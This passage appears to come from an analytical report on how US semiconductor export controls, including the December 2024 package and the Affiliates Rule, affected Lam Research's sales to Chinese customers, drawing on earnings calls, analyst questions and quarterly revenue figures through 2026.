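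BIS had already tried to make such substitution harder. In December 2024 it told exporters to investigate when a new customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a listed company, or asks for a product the supplier designed for a customer now on the list. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) advised exporters to consider stronger checks on their customers as a result.

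### Do foreign rivals take the lost sales?

The committee concluded that BIS should restrict far more machines throughout China, because Chinese companies can pass equipment and knowledge to one another faster than BIS can list the companies. It proposed controls on every machine that can process 300 mm wafers, the standard size in modern fabs. It also wanted BIS to list CXMT and companies that make logic chips at 45 nm or below. These measures would probably end most of Lam's remaining sales to Chinese-owned fabs.

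The industry objects that US controls shift sales to foreign competitors. The committee's own figures partly support this. In 2024, Lam, Applied Materials and KLA together sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were already on a US list, while TEL sold $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. Between 2022 and 2024, the US companies' sales to such customers fell by 56%, while those of TEL and ASML more than tripled.

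TEL's figure is the relevant one for Lam because ASML mainly sells lithography machines. But the data do not show that TEL took the sales Lam lost in December 2024. Partial figures for early 2025 suggest that TEL's and ASML's combined sales to restricted companies fell slightly from their 2024 level, though the committee thought the two companies might only have delayed some shipments.

Chinese toolmakers could also gain. Their share of the Chinese market rose from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023. The committee accepted that narrow controls help these companies, because they can replace a few restricted machines at a time while Chinese fabs keep buying the rest from abroad. It argued that a broad ban would force them to replace everything at once, with fewer working fabs in which to test their products.

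The committee and the toolmakers agree that US companies face tighter limits than their foreign rivals. The committee wants Japan and the Netherlands to adopt matching controls. If they refuse, it wants BIS to apply US rules to their machines. That would protect Lam from losing sales to TEL, but it would not restore the sales Lam has lost. The committee expected chip production to move to other countries, and it cited a former ASML chief executive who foresaw only "a temporary hiccup" in demand. But in 2022, Bettinger expected most of the blocked Chinese spending to disappear from the following year's market, which suggests that even a temporary drop in demand could be expensive for Lam.

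### Changes since December 2024

In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to any company in which a listed company owns 50% or more. The restrictions also apply to companies owned through a chain of such holdings. For instance, Lam would need a licence to supply a mature fab that SMIC majority-owned, even if BIS had never listed the fab. The committee welcomed the rule but noted that Chinese companies can cooperate without owning one another. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, initially for one year.

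After the December 2024 package, suppliers could still sell to several large mature-node foundries, including Hua Hong. For Hua Hong, the package only withdrew a general authorisation that had let suppliers ship certain controlled items to its Grace subsidiary without individual licences. In April 2026 BIS used is-informed letters to restrict supplies to Hua Hong factories, without adding the company to the Entity List or publishing a rule.

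## What Lam told investors and what its revenue did

Lam publishes revenue forecasts only one quarter ahead. A restriction that reduces orders a year later may not change the forecast, so the best evidence of what each update cost Lam comes from executives' answers to analysts' questions.

### No material effect in October 2023

The day after BIS released the first update, Lam forecast revenue of $3.7 billion, plus or minus $300 million, for the December 2023 quarter, up from $3.48 billion in the quarter just ended. Archer said Lam's "early assessment" showed no material impact on its forecast business.

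Revenue for the quarter was $3.76 billion, slightly above the middle of the range. This was a weak test of Archer's assessment, because the rule took effect on 17 November, about five weeks before the quarter ended on 24 December.

On Lam Research's October 2023 call, Krish Sankar of TD Cowen asked what the new rules would cost, but other analysts seemed more concerned with whether Lam's Chinese sales could stay so high. Timothy Arcuri of UBS estimated that Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment at an annual rate in the high $20 billions, and asked if that could last. Archer would not forecast 2024, but he expected demand for mature-node chips to support Chinese investment for several years. Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how much of the recent strength came from the government's clarification of the 2022 rules. Bettinger did not give an amount, but said Chinese customers had described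 plans stretching several years ahead.

Chinese orders were still unusually profitable. Lam's gross margin rose from 45.7% in the June 2023 quarter to 47.9% in the September quarter, while China's share of revenue rose from 26% to 48%. Bettinger attributed the higher margin mainly to customer mix. He told Toshiya Hari of Goldman Sachs that the June margin was a reasonable baseline once the mix returned to normal.

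On the same call, Lam raised its estimate of worldwide wafer fabrication equipment (WFE) spending in 2023 from the mid-$70 billion range to about $80 billion. Bettinger said the increase came mainly from lithography and from restricted Chinese fabs, whose spending Lam had not been able to see fully. Lam left its own revenue forecast unchanged. The fabs it could no longer supply were evidently buying more equipment from other companies than Lam had thought.

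### From unchanged guidance to a $700 million loss

Investors expected new restrictions before December 2024. MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024) records that in October Arcuri assumed there would be additions to the Entity List and asked how they and a consolidation of mature-node fabs would affect 2025. Archer expected Chinese equipment spending and China's share of Lam's revenue to fall in 2025, but he did not say how much of the fall he attributed to new rules. For the December 2024 quarter, Lam forecast revenue of $4.3 billion, plus or minus $300 million, with about 30% from China.

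After BIS released the package on 2 December, Lam said it had no plans to update its guidance, according to TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Giant KLA Predicts 20% Drop in China Sales for 2025* (2024). On 29 January 2025, Bettinger told analysts that Lam had expected about $700 million of 2025 revenue from the newly restricted customers and could no longer ship to them. Those sales would have been "a little bit second half weighted".

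The two statements are consistent because they cover different periods. The guidance was for a quarter with four weeks left, while the $700 million was for all of 2025. Spread evenly over the year, that comes to about $54 million every four weeks. Lam could have lost that much in December and still finished well within its $300 million margin. Lam Research (2025) reported revenue of $4.38 billion for the quarter, above the middle of the range.

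The $700 million was about 4% of Lam's 2024 revenue of $16.2 billion, or about 12% of its roughly $6 billion in revenue from China that year. At Lam's average gross margin of 48%, sales of that size would have produced about $340 million in gross profit. Lam gave no profit estimate, and its margin on these sales may have been different.

Several analysts tried to work out where the loss would appear. Lam expected revenue from its Customer Support Business Group, which sells the Reliant machines, to be roughly flat in 2025 after growing 11% to $6.6 billion in 2024. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein thought this looked low, since Lam was also forecasting strong sales of NAND upgrades, which he assumed would mostly count towards the same group. According to Fusion Media's *Earnings call transcript* (2025), he then asked whether Lam had sold these customers $700 million of Reliant machines in 2024. Bettinger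 replied that the figure was what Lam had expected them to spend in 2025, and that "a lot of that would have been Reliant".

Bettinger expected Reliant sales to fall partly because of the new listings, but also because there was little investment in mature nodes outside China and he expected equipment spending in China to weaken.

C.J. Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald noticed that Lam's revenue guidance of $4.65 billion for the March 2025 quarter implied strong growth if it continued all year. Four such quarters would total $18.6 billion, 15% more than in 2024, while Lam expected WFE spending to grow only slightly. Muse asked whether revenue would fall in the second half. Bettinger declined to forecast it but told analysts to allow for the timing of the lost Chinese orders.

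### How rivals and investors responded

In December, KLA's chief financial officer, Bren Higgins, had told a UBS conference that the new rules would reduce the company's 2025 revenue by about $500 million, with 70% of the loss in new systems and 30% in services. KLA's revenue in the September 2024 quarter was $2.84 billion, or about $11.4 billion a year at that rate, so the expected loss was about 4% of revenue, nearly the same proportion as Lam's. Higgins also expected KLA's Chinese revenue to fall by about 20% in 2025, and China's share of its sales to drop from roughly 40% to the high 20s.

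Applied Materials (2024) said on 3 December that it was keeping its guidance for the first quarter of its 2025 fiscal year. It gave no dollar estimate, and its expected loss over the following year can't be inferred from guidance for one quarter. ASML expected no direct material effect in 2024 and said any effect in 2025 would fall within its existing forecast.

Lam's shares rose about 5% in after-hours trading on the day of the January call. Its revenue and earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts, so the rise doesn't show how investors judged the $700 million loss by itself. Investors had also known KLA's estimate for several weeks, which probably made Lam's less surprising. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026) reports that the shares later rose more than 300%, from $75 in January 2025 to $314 in late September 2026, and describes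 AI-driven demand as the main source of Lam's recent growth.

### Lam's revenue from China by quarter

The table starts with the last quarter before the October 2022 rules, then covers every quarter from June 2023.

| Quarter | Total revenue | China's share | Revenue from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | $5.07 billion | 30% | $1.52 billion |
| June 2023 | About $3.2 billion | 26% | About $0.8 billion |
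| September 2023 | $3.48 billion | 48% | $1.69 billion |
| December 2023 | $3.76 billion | 40% | $1.49 billion |
| March 2024 | $3.79 billion | 42% | $1.61 billion |
| June 2024 | $3.87 billion | 39% | $1.51 billion |
| September 2024 | $4.17 billion | 37% | $1.54 billion |
| December 2024 | $4.38 billion | 31% | $1.36 billion |
| March 2025 | $4.72 billion | 31% | $1.46 billion |
| June 2025 | $5.17 billion | 35% | $1.81 billion |
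| September 2025 | $5.32 billion | 43% | $2.29 billion |
| December 2025 | $5.34 billion | 35% | $1.87 billion |
| March 2026 | $5.84 billion | 34% | $1.99 billion |
| June 2026 | $6.72 billion | 26% | $1.75 billion |
| September 2026 | $8.22 billion | 35% | $2.89 billion |

Hsiao's *Lam Research signals declining Chinese revenue, eyes growth in advanced manufacturing* (2024) gives Lam's China revenue in dollars from September 2023 to September 2024. For the quarters from December 2024 to June 2026, the China figures are total revenue multiplied by China's rounded percentage share, so they could be wrong by about $30 million. The totals come from Lam's results, including those for the March 2025, September 2025, December 2025 and June 2026 quarters. Lam's results also give China's share for the March 2025, June 2025 and March 2026 quarters. The share for December 2025 comes from Belcourt's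 *LRCX -- FQ2 FY2026 Earnings Review*, and those for September 2025, June 2026 and September 2026 come from EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026).

China's 48% share in the September 2023 quarter was high mainly because sales elsewhere fell. Revenue from China rose only 11% from a year earlier, while revenue from the rest of the world halved, from about $3.6 billion to $1.8 billion. If total revenue had stayed at its year-earlier level, the same Chinese sales would have made up 33% of it.

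The October 2023 update had no obvious effect on these figures. Over the next four quarters, revenue from China averaged $1.54 billion, about the same as just before the October 2022 rules. That average was below the September 2023 quarter, but Bettinger had already said that Lam's business in China would probably not stay quite so strong. The figures fit Lam's statement that the update had no material effect, though they can't show whether Lam would have sold more without it.

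Lam's revenue from China fell by about $185 million in the December 2024 quarter, and China's share of its revenue fell from 37% to 31%. Lam had already forecast a share of about 30% in October, before BIS released the second update. On its total forecast of $4.3 billion, that meant about $1.3 billion from China, slightly less than it actually earned. Any sales it lost to the new rules in the last four weeks of the quarter were too small to push Chinese revenue below the forecast.

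### Can Lam have lost $700 million while its Chinese sales grew?

Lam's revenue from China rose in 2025, the year it expected to lose the $700 million. The quarterly figures add up to about $7.4 billion, compared with $6.0 billion in 2024. Revenue from China was higher in the second half of the year than in the first, although Bettinger had expected slightly more of the lost orders to come in the second half. Sales elsewhere grew faster, and total revenue rose 27% to $20.6 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. China's share fell, as Bettinger had predicted, but only from about 37% to 36%.

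The $700 million estimate compares Lam's sales with what it would have sold without the new restrictions, so this growth doesn't refute it. Suppose Lam had expected $6 billion in revenue from China in 2025, including $700 million from the restricted customers. Losing those customers would leave $5.3 billion. If other Chinese customers then bought $2.1 billion more than Lam had expected, its revenue from China would be $7.4 billion, but it would still have lost the $700 million.

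The net loss may have been smaller if some of the extra orders came from fabs that expanded because their restricted competitors could not. Lam does not publish its revenue by customer, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the growth happened this way. Its China revenue also includes sales to foreign-owned fabs there, although Lam has repeatedly said that most of it comes from Chinese companies.

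Lam doesn't report Reliant sales separately either. It includes them in customer support revenue, which rose from $3.1 billion in the first half of 2024 to about $3.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Reliant sales may have fallen, as Bettinger expected, while sales of spare parts, services and upgrades grew by more.

Lam may receive money for a machine well before it counts the sale as revenue. At the end of September 2023, it held about $1.7 billion in deferred revenue, including advance payments from customers. A rule change can affect new orders immediately while revenue from older orders continues to come in.

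Lam's Chinese revenue from sales that needed an export licence would show how much of its business there depended on BIS's approval. It would not show how much Lam would have sold to customers for which it never applied for a licence. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had asked Lam for this figure in November 2024, as the first of its requests.

### Lam's later warnings

On a call in October 2025, Lam gave another estimate, for newer restrictions. It expected to lose about $600 million of revenue in 2026 and China's share to fall below 30%, according to Alpha Spread's summary, *Lam Research Corp* (2025). Belcourt attributes the loss to the Affiliates Rule, which BIS suspended that November. The estimate was for additional lost sales, so it did not replace the $700 million estimate from the year before.

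China supplied about 32% of Lam's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, more than Lam had forecast. The suspension may be part of the reason. Revenue from China fell to about $1.75 billion in the June quarter, when BIS restricted supplies to Hua Hong, then rose to $2.89 billion in the September quarter. Lam's regional totals don't show whether the Hua Hong restrictions caused the dip.

Lam said in its October 2026 quarterly filing that expanded US licensing requirements had limited its access to the Chinese market and reduced its revenue, and that the effect could grow, according to EconoTimes. In the quarter just before the filing, Lam earned more than twice as much in China as in the December 2024 quarter. The requirements may still have reduced its revenue, because Lam might have earned even more without them. The filing is weak evidence of how much Lam lost, since companies routinely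 list such risks and EconoTimes reports no dollar estimate. Lam also warned that the requirements left it more exposed to foreign competition, but did not name the companies that might benefit.
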